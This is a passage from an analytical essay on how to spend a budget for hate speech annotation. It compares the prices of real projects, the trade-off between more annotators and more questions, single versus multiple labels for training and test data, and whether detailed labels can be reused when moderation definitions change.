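Training costs, by contrast, don't grow with the number of comments. Ten annotators who each train for ten hours at $12 an hour cost $1,200, which adds 3 cents per comment to a dataset of 40,000 and $1.20 per comment to a dataset of 1,000. A detailed rulebook for a single question is therefore easiest to justify in a large project, although annotators who keep looking up rules will also work more slowly.

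The formula also leaves out the cost of answers that are later discarded. Kennedy and colleagues excluded 31.6% of their annotators, and most of the excluded annotators' answers cost as much as anyone else's. A builder who expects to discard a third of the answers needs to budget for 50% more of them.

### Two real prices

Kennedy and colleagues paid each annotator $7 to label a batch of 26 comments, which took a median of 49 minutes. Only 20 of the comments were new, so each new comment cost $0.35 per annotator, or $1.40 with the planned four annotators. As a check, $7 for each of the 11,143 annotators comes to about $78,000, or $1.56 for each of the 50,070 comments in the dataset.

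The TikTok project was much cheaper. Its annotators answered two yes-or-no questions: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant if both answers were yes.

Hakimi and colleagues give a price of $0.083 per label, a total of $416 divided by 5,000 comments. But six people read each of 250 comments, three read each of another 950, and one read each of the remaining 3,800. That makes 8,150 sets of answers at about $0.05 each, so a comment with three annotators cost about $0.15.

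| | Measuring Hate Speech, 2019 | TikTok comments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per comment | Up to 10, plus questions about the target group | 2 |
| Pay per hour | $8.57 (median) | About $12 |
| Time per comment read | 113 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Price per set of answers | $0.35, without platform fee | $0.05, with platform fee |
| Price per comment | $1.40 with four annotators | $0.15 with three annotators |
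| Comments for $10,000 | About 7,100 | About 65,000 |

The ninefold difference in price can't be attributed solely to asking ten questions instead of two, because the projects paid different wages, in different years, for different tasks, and only one of the prices includes a fee. With three annotators, the 2026 wage and the 2026 fee for both projects, the Measuring Hate Speech price would rise to about $1.96 per comment, nearly 13 times the TikTok price. Overlap accounts for a factor of 1.3 and the time per comment for a factor of about 10.

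The extra questions can explain only part of the 113 seconds that workers on Measuring Hate Speech took. The TikTok annotators gave two answers in about 11 seconds, or less than 6 seconds per answer even if reading took no time. At that pace, ten questions and two more about the target group would take at most 69 seconds.

The time annotators spent on instructions and on questions about themselves accounts for part of the remainder. Comments from Reddit and YouTube can also be longer than the TikTok comments, which had a median of 13 words.

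Annotators probably also get faster with practice. Hakimi and colleagues paid for 24 seconds per comment in the qualification test, 18 in the pilot and just under 10 in the main round, where each annotator labelled about 1,100 comments. These are paid times, which may differ from how long people actually took. But a worker who stops after 26 comments has no chance to speed up. The price therefore depends on the number of comments per person as well as the number of questions, and a builder who wants ten questions can save money by keeping the same annotators for longer.

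### More time with abusive text

Annotators of hate speech are paid to read abuse, and more questions keep them looking at each comment for longer. The annotators of Measuring Hate Speech spent 49 minutes each, or about 9,100 hours in total. The six TikTok annotators were paid for a combined 26 hours.

A worker on Measuring Hate Speech read 26 comments and finished in under an hour, while each TikTok annotator read more than 1,300 over several hours. Keeping annotators for longer saves money but concentrates the exposure on fewer people.

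Hakimi and colleagues warned annotators about the content beforehand, let them pause or withdraw without penalty, and did not tie their pay to speed. They still mention the psychological risks of sustained exposure, and say that reducing this exposure is one reason to study automatic labelling.

The price of the labels reflects the strain on annotators only if the builder pays to reduce it. For example, ten minutes of paid rest after every fifty minutes of work would add 20% to the wage bill. Adding annotators means that more people read each comment, while adding questions makes the same people think about it for longer, with questions such as whether it calls for killing anyone. Neither project measured which is worse for annotators.

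### What the money does to the error

Generalizability theory, a branch of the study of testing, splits the error in a score by its source. If R annotators each answer the same Q questions about a comment and the builder averages the answers, the error variance is:

error variance = A/R + C/Q + E/(R × Q)

The error variance is the average squared distance between a comment's score and the score it would get from unlimited annotators and questions.

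- A is annotator variance, which measures how far people differ in their overall view of a comment. It includes annotator severity, but also a joke that one person misses and another gets.
- C is comment-by-question variance, which measures how far a comment's position depends on the question. A calm call for violence scores high on violence and low on insult.
- E is the remainder, such as a misclick or one person's odd reading of one question about one comment.

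Adding annotators reduces A and E, and adding questions reduces C and E. Only more annotators can reduce A.

The next table uses invented values of A = 0.5, C = 0.2 and E = 1, with the same reading and answering times as before.

| Questions | Annotators | Error variance | Annotator time per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.35 | 140 seconds |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.62 | 50 seconds |
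| 10 | 4 | 0.125 + 0.02 + 0.025 = 0.17 | 200 seconds |
| 4 | 5 | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20 | 130 seconds |

Ten answers from one person reduce the error much less than one answer from each of ten people, although they are also cheaper. The last row, four questions with five annotators, has the best balance of time and error. It takes less time than one question with ten annotators and has a much smaller error. Its error is close to that of ten questions with four annotators, and it takes about two thirds of the time. The best combination would be different with other values of A, C and E, so a builder should estimate them from a pilot in which several people answer every question about the same comments.

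Correcting for severity removes part of A, which makes extra annotators less valuable and extra questions more so.

C counts as error only if the target is broader than the question. If a platform wants to know whether comments call for violence, and asks exactly that, it doesn't matter that the same comments would score differently on insult. In the example, one question with ten annotators would then have an error variance of 0.15. If the platform wants to measure hatefulness in general but asks only about violence, the error variance cannot fall below 0.20, however many annotators it hires.

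"Is this hate speech?" falls in between, because it covers the whole construct but is open to definition bias. C could be small if everyone follows a rulebook, and the money would then be better spent on more annotators or comments. If annotators get only a one-sentence definition, C could be large, and using ten of them would mostly make the measurement more precise without correcting the definition bias.

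The formula treats the questions as a random draw from a larger set of equally good ones, but dataset builders choose their questions deliberately. It also doesn't account for errors that all annotators share on all questions.

The formula also explains why each additional annotator helps less than the last. Wong and Paritosh (2022) measured this in *k-Rater Reliability* by twice repeating a well-known exercise in which people rate how similar two words are. Each time, they collected 13 ratings for each of 353 word pairs. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.574, while averages of 13 ratings had a reliability of 0.940. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the gain from r, the reliability of one rating:

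reliability of the average of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a single-rater reliability of r = 0.574, four raters give a reliability of about 0.84. The first three extra raters add about 0.27, and the next nine add only about 0.10. Hate speech judgements may start from a lower reliability, and the gains would then shrink more slowly as raters are added.

The formula applies to averages of ratings. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no questions.

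### Fixed budgets for training data

Several studies have examined whether a fixed number of labels should go to more comments or to more annotators per comment. The answer depends on whether the labels will train a classifier or test one.

For training, it is usually better to label more comments than to collect several labels for each comment. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared ways to allocate 12,000 labels. It simulated smaller budgets by drawing labels at random from existing datasets with several labels per example. In one of its four tasks, detecting offensive statements, classifiers trained on 12,000 statements with one label each scored 81.5 on average, while those trained on 4,000 statements with a majority label from three annotators scored 80.4. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.5, so this gap alone would not be very convincing, but single labels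 gave better results in all four tasks and with every classifier tested.

They also trained classifiers, ignoring the budget, on 12,000 statements that all had the best available label. These classifiers scored 82.0, a gain of half a point, but using three annotators per statement would triple the labelling cost.

Chen and colleagues then tried relabelling only the doubtful cases. They bought one label for each of 10,000 examples, trained a classifier on them, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples it fitted worst. This scored 81.6 on offensive statements, no real improvement on 81.5, and 62.0 against 61.3 on sentiment, which had four categories. Relabelling 1,000 random examples instead gave lower scores on all four tasks, so the benefit comes from choosing which examples to relabel.

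Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) found that single labels are often better for training, but that relabelling can be worthwhile depending on the kind of classifier, the accuracy of the workers and the size of the budget. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled amounts of error to labels for images of handwritten digits and found that relabelling became more important as errors became more common.

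The budget can matter as much as the error rate when choosing which labels to buy. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) mixes cheap, unreliable labels with costly, reliable ones. When cheap labels cost 50 cents each, buying only reliable labels gave the best results at budgets of $1,025 and above. When cheap labels cost one cent each, they were still worth buying at much larger budgets.

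This makes the result for offensive statements a slightly uncertain guide to hate speech. Annotators with only a short definition often disagree badly, and their labels may be noisy enough to make relabelling worthwhile.

Three labels can also be used without taking a majority vote. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) compared training on majority labels with training on every annotator's label separately. Separate labels worked better when the classifier was a good match for the data, but majority labels were safer when it wasn't. Classifiers trained on majority labels also gave misleading probabilities, which is a drawback for a platform that sends comments to human reviewers in order of their scores. The comparison of 12,000 with 4,000 discarded the split votes in its three-label version, so it may slightly undervalue triple labelling.

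A builder who buys one label per comment still needs some overlap between annotators to estimate their severity, but not much. If every annotator also labels the same 50 comments, which requires 50 extra sets of answers per person, the standard error of an annotator's severity on a single yes-or-no question can be as low as 0.28 logits.

### Fixed budgets for test data

A common use of test comments is to find out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, the best way to do this is to buy one label for each of as many comments as possible. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings on smaller budgets, and one label per comment consistently did best. Builders often put more annotators on test comments than on training comments because a test needs accurate answers, but this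 wastes money when the test is for comparing two such classifiers.

If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. Wrong labels shrink the apparent gap between two classifiers, so a true gap of one percentage point looks like 0.60 points with single labels and 0.79 points with majority labels, which is 1.32 times as large. For the same money, the builder could label three times as many comments once each, which reduces the random noise by a factor of about 1.73 (the square root of three). Labeling more comments is the better choice whatever the annotators' accuracy, because a majority of three never makes the apparent gap more than 1.5 times as large.

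The proof makes assumptions that may not hold for hate speech. It requires each comment's annotators to be right more often than wrong, where "right" means the answer that a majority of all possible annotators would give. Their mistakes must also not favour the worse classifier. If annotators and one classifier both overreact to slurs, single labels could make that classifier look better than it is. A majority vote may not fix this, because many annotators may make the same mistake.

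Dorner and Hardt list other exceptions, including when the builder wants to know how accurate a classifier is, not just which of two is better. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, the annotators are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The classifier will match only 74% of single labels and about 82% of majority labels. A platform deciding whether a classifier is good enough to remove posts automatically needs to know its true accuracy, so it should pay for more careful labels.

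Another exception is when the comments themselves are expensive. Ordinary comments cost almost nothing to collect, but hateful ones are rare. If a builder has found only 500 comments that are likely to call for violence, it may make sense to have several people label each one. The theorem is also about accuracy, whereas researchers mostly compare hate speech classifiers by F1.

The answer changes more clearly if the test compares a model with the whole spread of human opinion. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated such tests in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, using patterns from real ratings of toxic comments and offensive tweets. They measured how easily a test could tell a near-perfect model from a slightly damaged copy. When they used mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's mean rating of a comment and the human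 mean, it was better to have fewer comments with more raters each, in some cases as many as 100. When they counted the comments on which each model came closer to the human ratings, adding comments tended to help more than adding raters.

These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice, the same people rate many comments. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) examined what difference this makes by resampling real ratings in two ways, one that ignored who gave them and one that kept raters' behaviour across comments. In the Stanford toxicity dataset, the same people rated batches of 20 comments. In DICES, 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The table gives the smallest number of ratings that could reliably reveal random changes to 30% of a model's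 answers, and the best number of raters at that budget. In each pair of figures, the first is without rater modelling and the second is with it.

| Dataset | Measure | Ratings needed | Best number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Accuracy | 500 → 2,500 | 1 → 1 |
| Toxicity | Mean absolute error | 500 → 1,000 | 9 → 20 |
| DICES | Accuracy | 5,000 → 5,000 | 40 → 40 |
| DICES | Mean absolute error | 1,000 → 1,000 | 40 → 100 |

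For mean absolute error, the best number of raters rises in both datasets, probably because of differences in how severe or lenient raters are. If the same five people rate a whole batch, adding raters, unlike adding comments, cancels out their shared leniency.

The numbers are approximate because the researchers tested every number of raters from 1 to 10 but then went up in steps of about 20. The move from 9 to 20 is therefore only two steps. When 20% of the answers were changed, the best number of raters for toxicity rose only from 8 to 10.

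When the metric is accuracy, the toxicity result agrees with Dorner and Hardt that one rater is best, but the DICES result does not. The difference may come from the simulated models, which are sets of resampled human ratings, so adding raters steadies both the models' answers and the human ones. An ordinary moderation classifier gives the same comment the same answer every time, so Dorner and Hardt's theorem seems the better guide when only accuracy matters.

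Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) found support for single ratings in a different field, the ranking of translation systems. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* uses nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. On a fixed budget, rankings were most repeatable with one rating per translation and more translations. Rankings were also more repeatable when the same person rated every system's version of a text, so that a harsh rater was harsh to all of them, and when all raters did an equal share of the work. The researchers caution that tasks where raters disagree in different ways may need a different approach.

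These studies all vary the number of annotators and comments but not the number of questions, so they don't show whether $10,000 is better spent on 7,000 comments with ten questions or on several times as many with one. A direct test would split a budget at random between the two designs, use the same pool of annotators, and compare the resulting classifiers on a third set of carefully labelled comments. Until somebody runs that test, paying for more questions has to be justified by how the extra answers will be used.

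### Cheaper mixtures

Four partial designs can save much of the cost of asking every annotator every question about every comment, and they can be combined.

With a filter question, the annotator first answers whether the comment is about a protected group, and sees the other ten questions only after a yes. Using the invented times from before, a comment that passes the filter takes 54 seconds and one that fails takes 14. Kennedy and colleagues expected about 18 of 26 comments to pass, which gives an average of 42 seconds, instead of 50 without the filter. In a sample where only 5% of comments pass, the average falls to 16 seconds. Filters therefore save the most time in samples that are mostly harmless.

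A filter question tempts annotators to answer "no" because that lets them skip the remaining questions. The builder can ask those questions after a random tenth of the "no" answers as well, which makes "no" a less reliable way to skip them and shows how many relevant comments the filter is losing.

Each annotator can answer only some of the questions, a design survey researchers call **matrix sampling**. Four annotators could each answer five of the ten questions, assigned so that every question gets two answers. In the earlier example, this cuts the time per comment from 200 to 120 seconds and raises the error variance only from 0.17 to about 0.20. The C term stays the same because the comment still gets all ten questions. If the builder uses the saved time to add annotators, the same 200 seconds cover between six and seven people, and the error variance falls to about 0.13.

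The many-facet Rasch model can handle the gaps, because it treats each answer separately and only needs enough overlap to connect annotators and questions. The design is better suited to producing one overall score than to a policy that acts on individual features, because each feature now has two answers instead of four. The builder could give every annotator the questions about violence and rotate the rest. Annotators' answers may depend on which other questions they see, so the subsets should be random.

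Asking all the questions about only a sample of the comments reduces the cost. Suppose one annotator answers the single question about each of 20,000 comments, and four annotators answer all ten questions about 2,000 of them. At the invented times and wage, without overlap or fees, this costs about $2,300, compared with about $13,300 if four annotators answered all ten questions about every comment. The sample shows what annotators mean when they say yes, and where their use of the label departs from the definition. Researchers can also add these answers to a finished dataset, as Herrmann and colleagues did for 21% of Hateful Memes.

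A purely random sample will contain few examples of rare features. The builder can sample more heavily from comments that got a yes, then correct for this with weights. A comment with a one in ten chance of selection then counts as ten comments. This works only if every comment has some chance of selection, so Kennedy and colleagues made sure this was true of their pool.

A builder who wants the majority of three answers to a yes-or-no question can buy two and add a third only when they disagree, because a third answer can't change the majority when the first two match. If each annotator is independently right 80% of the time, two of them disagree on 32% of comments, so this takes an average of 2.32 answers per comment instead of 3. Dorner and Hardt suggest that such a scheme might make multiple labels more competitive with single ones, but they did not analyse it.

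Dorner and Hardt recommend starting with several annotators on a small sample, even for a dataset that will have one label per comment. The annotators' disagreements show whether the instructions need work. If the builder also asks all the candidate questions, the pilot will provide estimates of A, C and E and real reading and answering times, enough to replace the invented numbers used here.

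## What classifiers and policies gain from several dimensions

A classifier may learn more when annotators answer several questions about each item instead of one, and their answers may still be useful after the platform changes its rules. The relabelled part of Hateful Memes offers some evidence on both points, because each of its memes has the original yes-or-no label as well as newer, more detailed ones.

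### Tone and content in Hateful Memes

Herrmann and colleagues labelled 2,030 of the memes for incivility (a matter of tone) and intolerance (a matter of content), the same distinction that Not Just Hate draws for tweets.

Half of the memes were neither uncivil nor intolerant, and 31% were both. Another 13% were only uncivil and 6% were only intolerant, so the two labels differ for about one meme in five. A platform that allows incivility but not intolerance would need both labels to treat those memes correctly.

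The researchers then checked which combination of the new labels best reproduced the old one.

| Rule for calling a meme hateful | Memes on which the rule matches the old label |
|---|---|
| Intolerant | 89% |
| Intolerant and uncivil | 88% |
| Intolerant or uncivil | 81% |
| Uncivil | 80% |

Only 35% of these memes had the old label "hateful", so calling every meme harmless would match that label 65% of the time. The old label is mostly a label for intolerance, but it was applied to some kinds much more consistently than others. It was given to 92% of racist memes, 92% of those showing gender intolerance and 91% of those showing religious intolerance, but only 35% of the 63 politically intolerant memes. Since 35% is also the rate for the whole sample, knowing that a meme is politically intolerant doesn't help predict whether it has the old label.

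The original annotators may have followed their definition correctly, since it listed characteristics such as race, religion and disability but not political opinion. However, someone who uses the dataset to find attacks on democratic opponents would miss most of them, and couldn't tell this from the single column of labels.

### Accuracy with old and new labels

Herrmann and colleagues trained two open models that process both images and text, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, on the old label, the two new labels, or all three. The table gives their accuracy on test memes.

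| Tested on | Trained on | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | Hatefulness | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Hatefulness | Incivility and intolerance | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Hatefulness | All three | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Intolerance | Hatefulness | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Intolerance | Incivility and intolerance | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Intolerance | All three | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Incivility | Hatefulness | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Incivility | Incivility and intolerance | 0.78 | 0.77 |
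| Incivility | All three | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The new labels alone did not make either model better at predicting hatefulness. They helped most with incivility, which the old label hardly records. Herrmann and colleagues recommend training on all three labels, which gave the best result in every comparison.

That recommendation is only partly supported. The test set had 407 memes, so a gain of five points is about 20 memes. The researchers also trained each model five times with different random starting points and measured average accuracy on a separate validation set. Adding the other labels raised accuracy on hatefulness from 0.64 to 0.73 for LLaVA and from 0.65 to 0.68 for Qwen. But LLaVA's accuracy on incivility didn't change, and its accuracy on intolerance and Qwen's accuracy on both fell by two to seven points. Qwen's results varied a lot between runs, partly because it sometimes gave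 answers that the researchers couldn't read as labels. The most convincing result is LLaVA's gain on hatefulness.

### Misses and false alarms

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. Herrmann and colleagues measured the share of harmful memes each model missed and the share of harmless memes it flagged, then subtracted the second from the first. A gap of zero means the two error rates are equal.

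| Model | Trained and tested on | Missed | Falsely flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Hatefulness | 75% | 1% | 0.74 |
| LLaVA | Intolerance | 52% | 9% | 0.42 |
| Qwen | Hatefulness | 58% | 4% | 0.54 |
| Qwen | Intolerance | 36% | 9% | 0.28 |

The researchers credit the more detailed labels for the smaller gaps. But the test labels changed along with the training labels. The model in the first row had to find hateful memes, while the model in the second had to find intolerant ones, which may be easier to spot.

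The accuracy table includes a fairer comparison, in which LLaVA was trained on the new labels but tested on hatefulness. The paper doesn't give the gap for this case, but the published accuracy (0.73) and F1 score (0.71) imply that the model missed about 57% of hateful memes and falsely flagged about 11% of the others, a gap of roughly 0.46. Because the published figures are rounded, the gap could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.6, which is still well below 0.74. So the training labels seem to explain much of the change.

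The value of finding these additional hateful memes is less clear. LLaVA's accuracy on hatefulness was 0.73 with either set of training labels, so each additional hateful meme it found came with about one more false alarm. A platform can often make the same tradeoff without buying labels, by lowering the score at which its classifier flags a post.

### Two earlier results

Kennedy and colleagues compared two ways of predicting their hate speech score from the text of a comment. In one, the language model RoBERTa-Large learned to predict the score directly. In the other, it learned to predict the answers to all ten questions, which the Rasch model then converted into a score. The researchers also gave this second version each annotator's severity, so that it could adjust for severity when learning from that person's answers.

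Predictions made through the ten answers had a correlation of 0.843 with the actual scores, compared with 0.839 for direct predictions. The two versions were tied overall, since the direct one had a smaller typical error on one measure (a root mean squared error of 1.08 logits against 1.12) and a slightly larger one on another. The actual scores came from all ten answers, so both versions depended on ten-question data, and the comparison only covers how to use the answers after buying them.

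The second version has the practical advantage that a moderator can see the predicted answers behind a high score. A comment might score highly because the model predicts that annotators will find a call for violence, or because it predicts that they will find several insults. The moderator still cannot see why the model predicts those answers.

Bianchi and colleagues tested classifiers trained on the six labels of Not Just Hate on two other datasets. These datasets only distinguished hateful from non-hateful text, so they counted a text as hateful if the classifier predicted discrimination, hostility or intolerance in general. On HatEval, their models scored 0.63 to 0.65 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. An earlier model trained on HatEval's own tweets had scored 0.52. On the immigration part of HateCheck, a collection of sentences written to test hate speech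 classifiers, their best model had an accuracy of 0.71, the same as an earlier model trained on the Davidson tweets. Their two smaller models had accuracies of 0.47 and 0.54.

The researchers conclude that more detailed labels improve detection, but the new models were also trained on different tweets, labeled by different annotators, and some used a different underlying language model. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have needed to train the same model on the same tweets with the six labels merged into one.

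HatEval's training tweets are also poor preparation for its test, which may be the main reason a model trained on other tweets beat the earlier model. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) notes that tweets containing certain terms are labelled "hate speech" at different rates in the official training and test sets. The paper's classifiers, trained partly on 2,000 HatEval labels, had an AUC of about 0.87 on held-out tweets from the training set but 0.66 and 0.68 on the official test set. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random hateful tweet above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

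### The same budget spent two ways

None of these studies is the direct test proposed earlier, which would spend the same amount on each design and compare the resulting classifiers. At the invented prices, and with four annotators per comment, $10,000 pays for labeling about 31,000 comments with one question or about 8,650 with ten.

Test labels collected with either the single question or the ten questions give an advantage to the classifier trained on the same questionnaire. It would be better to have trained moderators label the test comments by the platform's written rules, without using either questionnaire, and discuss the difficult ones.

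A third classifier, trained on a random 8,650 of the single-question comments, would show how much of any difference comes from the extra answers and how much from having fewer comments. It would need no additional labels. The number of comments could matter a good deal, since *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) reports that small and sparse datasets are a bigger problem for classifiers that predict several labels than for those that predict one.

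The test set must also be fairly large. If two classifiers disagree on 15% of 2,000 test comments, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the test could miss a real gain of one point.

Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, worked out part of the answer mathematically. In their model, a detailed annotation gives K noisy answers about an example, and an overall label gives one noisy weighted average of the same K features. The goal is to predict all K features on a fixed budget. If the weights are known, buying some overall labels helps only when

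price ratio × noise ratio × sum of squared weights > K

The price ratio is the cost of a detailed annotation divided by the cost of an overall label, and the noise ratio is the error variance of one detailed answer divided by that of the overall label. With ten equally weighted features, whose squared weights sum to 0.1, and a noise ratio of 1, overall labels are worth buying only if the price ratio exceeds 100. In the pricing example it is 3.6, so a platform that needs all ten answers should spend its whole budget on detailed annotations. The threshold is even higher if the weights are unknown.

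Most platforms want to predict the overall label, which the paper doesn't treat as a goal. For that goal, detailed annotations are the better purchase in the same model if the left-hand side is below 1. With ten equally weighted features, equal noise and independent errors, it is 0.36, so asking the ten questions is clearly the better purchase.

But one person's ten answers about a comment are unlikely to have independent errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the ten answers contain as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and the two designs are equally good. If the correlation is higher, the single question is better. This calculation assumes that annotators understand the single question as the builder intended, so it leaves out definition bias, one of the main reasons for asking several questions. It also assumes a simple linear relationship between the text and the answers.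 Still, it suggests that the builder should run a pilot to measure how strongly errors are correlated before choosing a design.

### The closest tests so far

Part of the TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues comes closest to the missing experiment. They had the language model GPT-5.2 label the same comments using two prompts. With one, the model judged directly whether a comment was anti-immigrant. With the other, it answered the same two questions as the human annotators, about topic and negative portrayal. The second prompt needs only a slightly longer answer, so the costs were probably similar.

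Classifiers trained on the model's labels for about 25,000 comments outperformed those trained on 3,800 human labels, but only when the model had answered the two questions.

Part of the two-question prompt's advantage may come from how it was tested, because the people who labelled the test comments had answered the same two questions. The single-question prompt also marked 30.2% of all the comments as anti-immigrant, compared with 21.8% for the two-question prompt and 21.7% for the human test labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from matching the humans' threshold, which a builder could also do by adjusting the classifier's cut-off.

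The researchers had switched to two questions because annotators agreed so little on one. Kappa was only 0.175 in a first pilot with a single question, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 in a later pilot with two. The pilots were separate rounds, so the extra question may not explain all of the difference.

Splitting the decision worked less well in Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), *To Jev or Not?*. They gave ready-made models a dataset's definition of hate speech and asked either for a single verdict or for an answer on each part of the definition, which a fixed rule then combined. Splitting significantly improved the results in 20% of comparisons and made them worse in about 37%. The macro-F1 of GPT-6 Sol, one of the strongest models they tested, changed by only 0.2 points on three of the four datasets and fell by 5.7 points on the other.

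The combining rule may explain some of the losses. For three datasets, a text counted as hateful only if the model classified it both as abusive and as targeting people for a relevant characteristic. If a model detects each property in 90% of hateful texts, and its errors are independent, it will detect both in only 81% of them.

This experiment split the questions when classifying texts and did not train on the answers, so it can't show which labels to buy. Its test labels also favour the direct question, at least for Measuring Hate Speech and HateXplain, where annotators chose the final category themselves. The two-question design did better on a test labelled with two questions, and the direct design was mostly competitive on tests labelled with one, which is a good reason to insist on independent test labels.

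Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, used single labels for training and full labels for evaluation to save money. Each of the 88,762 chatbot prompts in the training set had one label, for the most prominent of 15 categories of harm. For the 15,063 validation and test prompts, annotators marked every category that applied, producing 24,034 labels. Keeping only one label per prompt would have lost at least 37% of them. The researchers did not train a comparison classifier on fully labelled prompts costing the same in total, but their design suits a builder who wants to know which harms a classifier misses and can't afford detailed labels for every prompt.

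### Deriving new labels from stored answers

Stored answers are more useful when the rules are likely to change, because the same answers can be recombined to fit a new rule, as with the parking comment under Dutch law.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, used this approach to label texts under three moderation policies. Their system, DECO, gives each text six scores from 0 to 10, for offensive wording, harmful topic, approval of what it describes, practical steps, vivid detail and neutral stance. The language model GPT-4.1 assigned the scores without access to the policies. The researchers then wrote a rule for each policy.

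| Policy | A text is unsafe if | Agreement with human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Wording scores above 2 | 82% |
| Intention | Topic and approval both score above 3, and approval is more than 2 points above neutral stance | 84% |
| Demonstration | Topic scores above 3, and either steps or detail scores above 4 | 98% |

One of the texts is a question about how to kill a person and get away with it. With hypothetical scores of 9 for topic, 6 for approval, 1 for neutral stance and 0 for steps and detail, it would be unsafe under the intention policy because it meets all three conditions, but safe under the demonstration policy because it contains no instructions. A platform that switched between these policies could relabel its whole dataset in seconds. To be stricter without changing policy, it could lower a threshold.

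The human majority in the table comes from five annotators who labelled 200 texts under each policy without seeing the scores. Pairs of annotators agreed 70%, 71% and 83% of the time, so the derived labels matched the majority more often than the annotators matched each other. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the percentages are not corrected for chance. If few of the texts contained instructions, for example, much of the 98% agreement could be due to chance.

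### A change the stored answers can't follow

Stored answers help a platform adopt a new definition only if annotators were asked about the features that definition uses. Suppose a platform has used the definition from Measuring Hate Speech and wants to switch to the one from Dynamic, a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. According to Paschalides and colleagues, the first definition covers hostile language, motivated by prejudice, that targets people for innate characteristics. The second excludes attacks on people just for being male, white or heterosexual. It also requires intent, so it doesn't count texts that merely report hate speech, and, unlike the first, it covers expressions of support for hateful organisations.

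The table applies both definitions to four invented comments.

| Comment | Old definition | New definition | Do the ten stored answers settle the new label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Women are vermin." | Hateful | Hateful | Yes, if "strongly attacking" can stand in for intent |
| "Men are vermin." | Hateful | Not hateful | Yes, the target group is stored |
| "The banner said women are vermin." | Not settled | Not hateful | No, nobody asked whether the writer was reporting |
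| "The Klan had the right idea." | Not hateful | Hateful | No, annotators who ticked no group skipped most questions |

The question about whether a comment attacks or defends a group can only partly replace the missing question about intent. The answers would probably identify a writer who quotes the banner to condemn it. But annotators might give middling answers for both a neutral report and a mild attack. The fourth comment is even harder because the filter question left hardly any answers to recombine.

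DECO, by contrast, has a score for neutral stance that could help with the banner, but it doesn't record the target of a comment, so a platform couldn't use it to exempt attacks on men. Zhang and colleagues note that their six scores leave out things a platform might need, including the target's identity, the speaker's identity and the surrounding conversation.

Past disputes about definitions are a good guide to future changes, though a builder can't foresee them all. Existing definitions differ in how they treat three things: who the target is, whether the writer endorses the words, and who the writer is. Asking annotators about the first two costs little. Annotators usually don't know the third, so the builder would need to store that information with the comment, if privacy rules allow.

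### What reuse saves

At the invented prices, labelling 10,000 comments costs about $3,200 with one question and $11,600 with ten. A team that asks all ten pays about $8,400 more, which it can recover only by avoiding later label purchases.

If the platform only stopped counting attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals as hateful, the owner of ten answers per comment would pay nothing. The owner of single labels would have to relabel only the hateful comments, because a narrower definition can't turn a "no" into a "yes". In the part of Measuring Hate Speech that Paschalides and colleagues used for testing, 24% of comments were hateful. At that rate, relabeling would cost about $800, so it would take more than ten such changes to recover the $8,400.

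A wider definition costs more because someone has to reread the comments labelled "no". If every change required relabelling all 10,000 comments, the extra questions would pay for themselves by the third change. With four questions instead of ten, the original dataset would cost about $6,000, and the extra questions would pay for themselves with the first change.

Switching fully to the Dynamic definition would eliminate most of the saving. A dataset owner who already has ten answers per comment would still need to ask one new question about each comment, either about intent, if the comment otherwise qualifies as hateful, or about support for hateful organisations, if it doesn't. This would cost $3,200, the same as buying a new single label. Searching for the names of hateful organisations could reduce the cost, but it would miss indirect support.

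Retraining a classifier may not require relabelling the whole dataset, which further reduces the value of stored answers. Shubeli and colleagues trained classifiers on one dataset and applied them to another, using Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain. These datasets define and collect hate speech differently. Without new labels, the average AUC on the new dataset was 0.67. It rose to 0.85 with human labels for 1,000 comments from that dataset, and to 0.89 with 2,000. At the invented prices, asking four annotators one question about each of 2,000 comments would cost about $650.

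Adding a language model's labels reduced the number of human labels needed. Depending on the pair of datasets, 200 to 800 human labels were enough to beat the best method that used no human labels. On HatEval's official test set, however, even 2,000 were not enough. These datasets differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in their labeling rules, so a platform that changes only its rules might need fewer new labels.

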